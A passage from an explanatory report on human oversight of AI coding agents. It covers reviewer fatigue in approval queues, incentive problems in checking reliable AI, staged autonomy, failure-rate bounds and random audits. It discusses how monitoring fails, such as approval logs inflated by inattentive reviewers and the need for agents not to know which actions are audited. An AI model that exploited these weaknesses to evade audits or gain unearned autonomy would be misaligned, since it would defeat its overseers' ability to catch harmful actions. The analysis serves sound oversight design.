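r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review before they start to miss dangerous ones. Each request beyond *C* lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With *C* = 25, the engineer's catch rate is 100 per cent for the first 25 requests, 50 per cent at the 50th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

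If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, an engineer who reviews all 200 actions catches about 38 per cent of the dangerous ones. The first 25 reviews are perfect, the next 40 are equivalent to 23.6 perfect reviews, and the last 135 are equivalent to 27, for a total of 75.6 out of 200.

Now suppose the team sorts its actions first and sends the engineer only 50, which include 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. The average catch rate over 50 reviews is 87 per cent, so the engineer catches about 70 per cent of all the dangerous actions. The engineer does a quarter of the reviewing and stops nearly twice as much harm, even though a fifth of the dangerous actions run without review.

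This result depends on sorting as well as fatigue. The shorter queue catches more only if the sorting puts at least 43 per cent of all dangerous actions into the 50 requests. If the team picked the 50 at random, they would contain a quarter of the dangerous actions and the engineer would catch 22 per cent, compared with 38 per cent from reviewing everything. In Turan's formula, a late review is less effective but still has some value, so reviewing an additional request of average danger always helps a little. A longer queue does harm when harmless requests arrive before dangerous ones and use up the engineer's attention. An engineer who could review all 200 in order of risk would catch 74 per cent, slightly more than by stopping after 50. But the agent waits for each approval, so the engineer has to review requests in the order the work produces them.

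### Turan's 125 actions

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, choosing hard cases and labelling them himself. They include 54 ambiguous cases, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. He marked 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. If the last two groups count as dangerous, two thirds of the set is dangerous, compared with 2 per cent of the software team's actions.

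A guard program gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and sent everything above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan first left out fatigue and assigned a penalty to each mistake: 50 for letting through an action that belonged on the blocked list, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for an unnecessary question. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones.

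He then made the simulated reviewer tire, and looked for the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Reviewer capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises with the escalation rate up to a point and then falls, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U. Choosing the best rate instead of escalating everything stops another 13 to 17 per cent of the dangerous actions. Capacity makes a bigger difference, since raising it from 10 requests to 50 when everything is escalated cuts the share of dangerous actions that gets through from 69 to 39 per cent. Even the best setting in the table lets through more than a fifth of them, which Turan attributes to a guard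 that is weak on such hard cases. He makes claims only about the curve's shape, not its level.

Some of the benefit may come from the order of the list. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125 actions, the formula with *C* = 25 gives about 52 per cent of them getting through under full escalation. Turan reports 57 per cent, so his dangerous actions probably came later than average, when the simulated reviewer was already tired.

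The larger problem is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve. He chose the slope, the floor and the capacities, and no person reviewed any of the 125 actions. He acknowledges that the inverted U follows directly from this assumption and proposes a study with people to measure the real curve. He also notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

His test of agreement also used simulated reviewers. Three personas played by a language model (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) labelled the same actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Three human engineers might agree more than this or less. If they differ at all in this way, the *p* in the ask-or-proceed rule depends partly on whom the team asks,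 and a guard that scores well against one engineer's labels may allow actions that another considers unsafe.

### Learning to defer

These mechanisms, which Turan does not claim to have invented, come from *learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which cases to decide and which to pass to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this approach ignores how good the person is. The ideal rule is to give each case to whoever is most likely to get it right, so a machine that is 60 per cent sure should keep a case if the available person would be right only half the time.

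In most models of deferral, the person decides the case from scratch, whereas an engineer at an approval gate sees the agent's proposed action and can simply agree. The basic theory therefore doesn't account for automation bias, and applying its results to approvals may overestimate how well the engineer will perform.

The ideal rule also doesn't limit how much work each person gets. If one analyst is better than the machine and every colleague, that analyst gets every case. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built DeCCaF to deal with this. One model estimates the chance that a transaction is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the total cost of errors without giving any analyst more than a set number of cases. The team can change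 those limits from day to day without retraining the models, for example when someone is on leave. Missing a fraud and raising a false alarm can carry different costs, like the unequal prices in Turan's test.

In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. It assumes that analysts perform as well on the last case of their quota as on the first and that cases never wait, so it accounts for the engineer's two-hour limit but not for the queue or fatigue.

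*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for human fatigue. For each image in a session of 100 or 200, it decides whether the machine or the person will classify it, based on the image and how many cases the person has already handled. Each case the person handles changes their accuracy on the next, so the system learns to save some of their attention for hard images later in the session. The simulated person's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period, then falls along an S-shaped curve.

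Zhang and colleagues score each method by its average accuracy over all possible divisions of work between machine and person. When the simulated person tired rapidly, falling from above 90 per cent accuracy to below 50 within 80 images, FALCON scored 72.4 and the best of four older methods scored 67.4. When the person stayed above 80 per cent throughout, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8. Here, dividing the work was no better than giving all of it to one of them, probably because the machine was right only about 65 per cent of the time on those images, so there was little reason to give it any work.

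FALCON assigns more cases to the machine as the person tires. That makes sense for labelling images, where somebody has to give an answer. For a command that deletes customer data, it is better to hold the request until the engineer is rested, but the model leaves out this option.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated their reviewers, but they compared one of their curves with data from real people. In an earlier study of mammogram reading, the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled for further examination fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 films in a row. This decline is much gentler than Turan's, and it reverses the result for the software team. If the engineer's catch rate falls steadily from 78 to 66 per cent over the first 100 requests and then stays there, reviewing all 200 catches 69 per cent of the dangerous actions, while reviewing the sorted 50 catches 60 per cent.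 The sorted 50 would have to include 92 per cent of the dangerous actions to match full review.

Mammogram readers are trained specialists, and an engineer who reviews approval requests between other jobs may lose concentration faster than they do. But whether more approval makes the team less safe or only slower depends on which curve applies, and only measured catch rates can show that.

### Paying people to watch a reliable machine

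In all these models, people can run out of attention. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, instead modeled people as choosing whether to use it. Checking takes effort, and if the AI is almost always right, checking almost never finds an error.

A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for each error caught, a careful check always finds an error that is there, and the AI errs with probability *p*. Checking is worth the reviewer's trouble only if

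bonus ≥ effort/p

If a reviewer needs $2 to make the effort of a check worthwhile, the bonus for catching an error must be at least $100 when the AI errs 2 per cent of the time, $400 at 0.5 per cent and $20,000 at 0.01 per cent. The firm pays only when there is an error to catch, so its average payment stays at $2 per request even as the AI becomes more reliable. This simplified calculation gets the size of the bonus right but leaves out the main difficulty.

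The average payment rises when the firm can see only whether the finished work is correct, not whether the AI or the worker made it correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general model of this kind and treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI's output is wrong with probability *p*. The worker chooses a level of effort that the firm can't observe, and corrects a wrong output with probability *q*, which rises with effort. The final output is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), and the firm pays according to whether it is correct.

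A worker who makes no effort and submits whatever the AI produced is right with probability 1 − *p*. Perfect checking raises that to 1, a gain of only *p*. If the firm pays a fixed amount for each correct output, that payment must again be at least effort/*p* to make checking worthwhile, but now the firm pays it on nearly every task. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it pays about $100 a task for $2 worth of effort. At 0.5 per cent, it pays $400 to prevent the expected loss of $10 in the example that opened this section. Yin and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected payment must be at least *C/p*, where *C* here is a constant that depends on how much effort the firm wants. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

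Yin and colleagues show that the required payment grows without limit as the error rate *p* falls, even with spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and pay for agreeing with colleagues. For these more general schemes, however, the minimum they prove grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p* if the worker is indifferent to risk. When the error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, the *C/p* minimum rises a hundredfold, while the logarithmic one only a little more than doubles. The required payment may be well above either minimum, so the theorem establishes that it grows but provides little information about how fast.

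The result also depends on pay never being negative. If the firm could fine a worker $100 for each wrong output, the threat would make a $2 check worthwhile at an error rate of 2 per cent, and the firm would pay almost nothing. Real employees can't be fined $20,000 for a missed error, but the model leaves out that they can lose a job or a reputation and that many care about doing the work well. A summary of Bastani and Cachon's research from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

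According to the same summary, a firm facing this cost may reasonably delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already found something similar in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation that wants effort from a person is more likely to let that person decide and invests less in making the AI reliable.

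Wharton's summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. Under the simplified formula, checking where errors are more likely lowers the bonus needed for each error caught. The agent errs on 2 per cent of the software team's 200 actions, so the bonus must be $100. It errs on 20 per cent of the ten live-system actions, so $10 is enough for those. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making checks easier, and under the formula halving the effort halves the bonus.

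Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in the AI's output on a small share of tasks where it knows the right answer, and pay workers a bonus for each planted error they correct. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the firm plants, not on how many the AI makes. If one request in 20 contains a planted error and the bonus is $40, the firm pays an average of $2 a request, which justifies a $2 check even when the agent itself never errs. Mitchell and colleagues suggested planted errors as a way to test reviewers, and in this scheme they also give reviewers a reason to read the requests.

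The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors, and Yin and colleagues warn that these should resemble the AI's natural ones. They suggest reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. On a software team, a planted delete command must also be harmless if the engineer approves it. If there is only time for 40 reviews a day, two planted requests take the place of two real ones.

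### If people do not tire

If the engineer caught the same share of dangerous actions at the 200th request as at the first, the inverted U would disappear. Reviewing every action would catch a share *q* of the dangerous ones. Reviewing a selection would catch *q* times the share of all dangerous actions that the selection contains, which is at most *q*. Requiring more approvals would still cost money and take time, but it would never make the team less safe.

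The ask-or-proceed rule still applies without fatigue, since fatigue is not part of it. Reviewing a harmless test run is still worth nothing and still costs $2. Requests still queue, and the engineer's time is still limited. Together these are enough to justify sorting the requests, though now for reasons of cost and speed.

Bastani and Cachon's argument also still holds, and it can restore the inverted U. In Yin and colleagues' model, workers choose their effort before they know whether a task contains an error, so their effort depends on how common errors are in the whole queue. Suppose the engineer earns $50 for each dangerous request caught. In a queue of 200 requests with four dangerous ones, a careful check earns $1 on average but takes effort worth $2, so the engineer skims. In a sorted queue of 40 that contains the same four, a careful check earns $5 on average, so the engineer reads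 each request. Adding the other 160 harmless requests therefore makes the team less safe, even if the engineer doesn't get tired.

People who reason this way may also behave very differently from one another. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much to verify, and finds that arbitrarily small differences in verification ability can produce sharply different behaviour. The simplified formula helps show why. With a bonus of $110 and errors in 2 per cent of requests, somebody who catches 92 per cent of errors gains slightly more than $2 from each check and checks everything, while a colleague who catches 90 per cent gains slightly less and checks nothing. A team that measures one engineer's diligence may therefore learn little about another's.

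Mistaken beliefs about the AI can do similar damage. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects and relies on an AI for part of each. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI improves the joint result, because the worker can safely put less effort into each project and complete more of them. A worker who overrates the AI puts in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. A worker who underrates it still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. Workers in the model do not tire, but their incentives matter. Because the firm pays for the AI, workers may put less effort into each project than the firm would like, even when they judge the AI correctly, and overrating it widens the gap. Qi and Wang propose correcting workers' beliefs about the AI, which is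 particularly useful when they overrate it, or charging them part of its cost, which leads them to put more effort into each project.

Some experimental evidence supports selective review even without assuming that reviewers get tired. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy they identified automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones. The experiment tested judgments of factual claims, though, and a confident AI that is wrong about an irreversible command, such as a deletion, can do much more harm.

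These explanations call for different remedies. Rest helps a tired reviewer but not one who has correctly worked out that checking isn't worth the effort. The software team could find out which explanation applies by planting harmless test errors at different times of day. If the engineer catches the early ones, misses the late ones and recovers after a break, fatigue is the likely cause, and shorter sessions should help. If the engineer misses them from the first request of the morning, the team should look at what it rewards and at what the engineer believes about the agent.

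## How much evidence justifies giving an AI more freedom

Staged autonomy lets a team estimate *p*, the chance that an action does harm, while limiting the damage the agent can do. The team keeps a separate record for each kind of action, because 1,000 trouble-free test runs are very weak evidence of whether an agent will delete the wrong customer data.

### Five stages

| Stage | What the agent does | What the team can learn |
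|---|---|---|
| Trial | Works on past cases, or on live ones without any effect | How often it agrees with what people did |
| Suggestion | Proposes actions that people carry out themselves | Whether its proposals are good enough to use |
| Approval | Acts after a person approves | How often people refuse |
| Sampled audit | Acts alone, and a person later examines a random share | How often it fails |
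| Acting alone | Acts without routine checks | Only the failures that somebody happens to notice |

*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for agents that analyse satellite images during disasters, divides the trial into two parts. In "replay", the agent works on archived emergencies, and the team compares its results with what analysts delivered at the time. In "shadow mode", the agent works on live events, but the team releases none of its results. The proposal notes that nobody had published either kind of study for such an agent, and concludes that the evidence supported only assistive roles. The software team could replay last year's tasks on a copy of its system and count the commands that would have done damage.

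*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an exact rule for when an agent gains freedom in a skill. People must be correcting its output less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier, the correction rate must be below a set ceiling, and a person must authorise the change. If the team has an automatic quality scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. The agent loses freedom automatically when corrections exceed a limit or its inputs become too unfamiliar. Oddly, an agent that never needed correcting could never gain freedom under this rule, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja, who work at the AI company Pheo, ran only a small pilot, which measured output quality and did not test the rule for gaining freedom.

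Bara recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with no critical errors in the period. Any team member can demote the agent at once. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds stress tests before a promotion and a cooling-off period after a demotion, so that the agent doesn't bounce between stages. Moving up slowly and down quickly makes sense when trusting a bad agent does more harm than holding back a good one. A week's delay in promoting a good agent wastes some reviewing time, but the team may lose a database if a bad one stays in place that long.

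*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a version of this that Microsoft already uses on the network behind its Azure cloud service. Agents that repair network faults start by giving advice. They gain authority if they consistently do well on several measures, including how often their repairs succeed, how often they act unnecessarily and how often people override them. If failures on one type of fault pass a threshold, a "circuit breaker" demotes the agents for that type only.

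### Levels and certificates

The most developed proposal for describing such stages comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define five levels by the role left to the user:

- **L1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator.** User and agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
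- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **L4, approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants to do something consequential.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run alone on a narrow task. Other work has adopted their levels of autonomy, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves.

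They also propose *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an independent body, along with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it, though minor updates might get a quicker review.

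Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success threshold, a user approves and rejects its actions, then offers advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

The software team could learn from a certificate of this kind how independently an agent behaves, but not how often it is right. An L4 agent might ask before deleting anything and still propose a harmful deletion one time in five. The evaluation could also be misleading, because a poor agent that never asks anyone anything would fail the unaided round and might get a low level, although nothing in its design makes it stop. If the success threshold is 95 per cent, an agent can pass while failing one task in 20. The team therefore still needs a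 record of failures.

### What a clean record supports

If an agent fails with probability *p* and its runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug-safety researchers use the same "rule of 3" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

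| Clean runs | Failure rate is probably below | Working days at 150 actions a day | Working days at 10 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | under 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 10% | under 1 | 3 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 300 |

The last two columns correspond to the software team's harmless actions and its live-system actions, assuming somebody checks every action. The record grows more slowly for live-system actions, where the team needs it most.

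One failure needn't end the trial, but it raises the number of runs needed to support "below 1%" to about 474. The team should not reset the counter and wait for 300 clean runs in a row, because an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time will produce such a streak after about 1,940 runs on average. A team that checks its record every day can avoid this problem with a *confidence sequence*, a bound that stays valid however often the team checks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends one for continuous monitoring.

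The more a failure costs, the lower the failure rate must be. Under the ask-or-proceed rule, a $2 review that catches 80 per cent of harmful actions stops being worthwhile when the failure rate *p* falls below 2/(0.8 × *L*), where *L* is the damage in dollars. If the damage is $2,000, the threshold is 0.125 per cent, and a team needs 2,400 runs without a failure to support a rate that low. If the damage is $200, 240 runs are enough. This standard is cautious because it uses the upper bound on the failure rate rather than the team's best guess.

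Counting work cycles, as Bara does, has a weakness, because the same number of clean cycles can contain very different numbers of audited actions. Suppose a cycle lasts two weeks and the team audits 20% of actions, Bara's suggested starting rate. Eight clean cycles then contain 160 audited live-system actions, which support an error rate below 1.9%, or 2,400 audited harmless actions, which support a rate below 0.13%.

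Short records are especially risky because users may soon see failures that testing missed. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of getting through a ten-run demonstration without a mistake. If a team releases it on that evidence, each user has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 uses, and trust lost that way can be slow to return. With a 1 per cent failure rate, that chance falls to 18 per cent, but it becomes more likely that someone will see a failure as the number of users grows. If ten colleagues each use the agent 20 times, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them sees it fail. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance for the same group is 18 per cent.

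### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that the future resembles the record, and with AI agents it often doesn't.

**The model changes.** *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Vendors may update an agent's model several times a year, but the live-system record takes 300 working days to reach 3,000 actions. If the team discarded the record after every update, the agent would never leave the lowest level of freedom. The team could instead rerun a fixed set of tests after each update. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for recording what coding agents do, would automatically demote an agent if such tests showed that an upgrade had made it worse. Researchers who study self-driving cars have also worked out how an earlier version's safe operation can count as evidence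 for a new version, but only under certain assumptions, such as that the new version is an improvement.

An agent that does well gets harder tasks, which its record doesn't cover. Evidence from a sandbox has the same limit. No customers use a private copy of the code, so 3,000 clean edits there don't show how the agent would treat a live database.

**Failures come in groups.** Suppose an AI completes 300 actions without a failure, ten in each of 30 tasks, and the actions within a task tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same reading of the instructions. The team then has closer to 30 independent runs than 300, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 10. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

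**A count of failures doesn't show what kind they were.** A log that records only "four failures" could mean that the agent stopped unnecessarily four times or that it deleted four tables. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar gap in records of safety monitors, which can raise false alarms or miss real dangers. It found that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such coarse data could produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

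An average success rate can also hide how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They note that two agents with the same success rate can fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other at random. A team can keep only the first agent away from the tasks it will fail. They also left harm out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent.

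A short record can't rule out rare, severe harm. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the software team would need three million actions without a failure, which would take about 60 years at 200 a day. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars and calls for combining operating records with evidence from design and verification. For the software team, that could mean keeping a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach, so that the record has to cover only the damage a backup can't undo.

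A team can also require less evidence by limiting early deployment and making claims only about the next stretch of operation, an approach Salako and Muhammad describe called "confidence bootstrapping". An agent with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 90 per cent chance of completing its next ten actions without a failure, but only a 5 per cent chance of completing the next 300. So 300 clean runs may justify a small increase in freedom, after which the team reassesses.

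### What an approval log measures

A record without failures supports giving an AI more freedom only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no side effects means little unless the methods for detecting them were thorough. In the approval stage, the reviewer has to detect failures, so the strength of the evidence depends on how thoroughly the reviewer checks.

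If a share *p* of requests is dangerous and the reviewer catches a share *q* of those, the log records refusals at a rate of *p* × *q*. Suppose 2 per cent of the requests from the software team's agent are still dangerous, and the engineer skims and catches 15 per cent of those. The chance that the log shows no refusals in 300 requests is then 41 per cent. Anyone who applies the 3/*n* rule to that log will conclude that less than 1 per cent of requests are dangerous, when the true share is 2 per cent. If a careful engineer catches 80 per cent of the dangerous requests, the chance of a log with no refusals is less than 1 per cent.

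The correct bound is 3/(*nq*). For the engineer who skims, 300 approvals without a refusal support no bound lower than 6.7%. If the engineer approves everything unread, *q* is zero and a log of any length supports no bound. Usually nobody knows *q*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that if the checker's reliability is unknown, one judgment per output is generally not enough to determine an AI's accuracy.

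Too much oversight can therefore lead to too much automation. An engineer who receives constant requests starts approving them by habit, and the team takes the resulting clean log as proof that the agent has earned more freedom. Under Weber and Taneja's promotion rule, a falling correction rate counts in the agent's favour, even if it falls because the reviewer is paying less attention. In Turan's model, a tiring reviewer's catch rate drops from 100 to 20 per cent, so corrections fall by four fifths while the agent stays the same. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional errors, but their promotion formula includes no measure of the reviewer's attention. Malik's use of human overrides as a measure has the same weakness.

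*Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) describes HumanLayer, an approval service that learns from past approvals to approve similar requests automatically. If people gave those approvals carelessly, the service will repeat any mistakes they made.

Some failures come to light even without a careful reviewer. Customers will notice missing records, which gives the team information that wasn't in the approval log. But a leaked password or a subtly wrong figure may go unnoticed for months.

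### Auditing a random sample

A team can make the agent's record more reliable by properly examining a few actions chosen at random. The choice must be random because an engineer would tend to pick actions where they already expect trouble. The agent also mustn't know which actions the team will check.

Suppose the software team lets the 150 apparently harmless actions run and audits eight of them a day, which takes 24 minutes. After 38 working days, the engineer has audited 300 actions, which takes 15 hours and costs $600. If all are clean and the audits catch every failure, the team can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent. If careful audits catch only 80 per cent of failures, the team needs 375 clean audits to make the same claim, at a cost of $750. The team can plant errors to measure the catch rate, but only roughly. An engineer who finds 16 out of 20 planted errors might have a true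 catch rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent.

Auditing a sample of actions helps the team estimate how often the agent fails, but it prevents few failures. At a true failure rate of 1 per cent, eight audits a day would find about one failure every 12 or 13 days, and the agent would make about 19 failures in that time. Sampled audits therefore suit actions that the team can undo. For actions on live systems, the team can keep the approval gate and have a second engineer re-examine a random few without seeing the first engineer's decision.

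Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine random checks with targeted ones. Each decision comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A person reviews every decision that scores below a threshold τ, and a random share γ of the rest. If γ is 5 per cent, each error found by a random check counts as 20, because about 19 others like it probably went unseen. One version of the method updates the threshold after every decision:

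τ ← τ + η[(1 − π)eH/π − α]

Here *H* is 1 if a person reviewed the decision and 0 otherwise, *e* is 1 if the decision was wrong, and π is the probability that a person would review it. The team chooses the step size η and the share α of all decisions that it allows to be both wrong and unreviewed.

This one-line rule implements staged autonomy. Suppose the software team sets both γ and η to 0.05 and tolerates one unreviewed error in 200 decisions. A single error found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.95, which sends almost every decision to a person. Each decision without such an error lowers the threshold by 0.00025, so the agent needs about 3,800 decisions, or 19 days, to regain its freedom.

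Gibbs and colleagues prove that the average rate of unreviewed errors exceeds the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/*T* after *T* decisions. The proof doesn't require independent failures or an unchanging agent, so it avoids two weaknesses of the 3/*n* rule. But the bound takes a long time to become useful. With the software team's settings, the margin is about one percentage point after 19 days and 0.1 points after 200 days. The method also assumes that the reviewer is always right. In tests on chatbot responses to unsafe requests, the method generally kept missed errors near the target, but 21 to 30 per cent of those responses were unsafe, compared with the software team's 2 per cent.

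An automated auditor would cost less, but its own error rate has to be measured. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* shows that an AI judge's error rate can depend on the runs it evaluates, so a rate measured on one agent doesn't generally apply to another. People still have to check part of the sample for each new agent.

### Slow promotion and fading attention

Waiting for more evidence also delays the benefits of autonomy. Anthropic has argued that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and Malik's account suggests how much a cautious team might lose. On Azure's network, the time to fix faults that agents handled alone fell from hours to minutes, and agents resolved more than 90 per cent of the best-understood faults without a person. Malik also reports no harm to customers. Malik is a Microsoft engineer describing the company's own system, and the account has no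 incident counts or comparison group, but long delays in repairing a network are clearly expensive.

The same calculation can include the cost of waiting. If each approval costs the software team $8 in delay as well as $2 in reviewing time, oversight stops being worthwhile below a failure rate of 0.625 per cent instead of 0.125 per cent. For damage of $2,000, the team then needs 480 clean runs instead of 2,400. It needs even fewer for mistakes that do less damage, so it can let the AI take most actions without approval early on while it continues to check deletions. Replaying old tasks adds to the record without delaying new work, though it can't replace evidence from the live system.

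A good record can also make people less careful. Bara calls this the "adoption paradox". As an AI becomes more capable, checking it becomes harder to justify but matters more. After 300 clean audits, an engineer has good reason to expect the next one to be clean. Sampling helps because eight audits a day are easier to do well than 200 approvals, but the engineer will still expect to find nothing wrong. Planting an error among the eight would give the engineer something to find every day, though Bara admits that teams under pressure may drop such checks first.

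For the same reason, a team should be wary of ending audits altogether when an agent reaches the last stage. One random audit a day takes three minutes. If an update raised the agent's failure rate to 5 per cent, a careful engineer doing these audits would find the first failure after about 20 working days on average. Without audits, the team would have to wait for somebody to notice the damage.

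## Experiments on trust and use after an AI makes mistakes

Anyone who uses an agent often enough will see it fail. People who argue for promoting agents slowly assume that such a failure, especially an early one, drives users away. That could mean users report less trust in the agent, use it less for the rest of the session, or work for an organisation that abandons it for good. Most experiments have measured reported trust and use within a session, and neither measure establishes whether an organisation will abandon the agent.

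### Betting on a model after watching it err

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments on forecasting. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read real students' applications and predicted each student's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same information.

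The experimenters randomly split participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true answer after each. Another made 15 forecasts of its own, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then made a single choice between their own forecasts and the model's to determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

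In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although it was always the better forecaster. People made 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model in forecasts about the students, and 90 to 97 per cent more on a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never watched it, though in one of the four experiments this difference could have been due to chance. Watching a person make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the person.

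The fall in use was smaller than the word "aversion" suggests, at least in the one comparison for which Dietvorst and colleagues give percentages in their text. In their largest experiment, with 1,036 people, some participants thought the model more likely than themselves to get a forecast exactly right. Among them, 63 per cent bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 per cent did if they had. The researchers ran this experiment as a replication because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

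Watching the model err also lowered people's stated trust in it, which was mostly a correction. In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts thought that 47 per cent of the model's would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while people who had watched only the model expected 28 per cent. The true figure was about 18 per cent, since the model would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10. People's mistake was in comparing the model with themselves. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected 37 per cent of the model's and 32 per cent of their own to be that accurate, when their own true figure was about 14 per cent. Although they still thought the model was slightly better, most people who had watched it bet on a human.

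This study is weaker support for the claim about early failure than its reputation implies. Every group that watched the model saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount. No group saw the model fail after a run of good forecasts, or do well after a single failure. A forecasting model is a little off nearly every time, whereas a coding agent may complete 19 tasks properly and delete a table on the twentieth. Participants also had to use the model for all the forecasts or none, while a software team can remove an agent's access to the live database and still let it run tests.

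### What a little control changes

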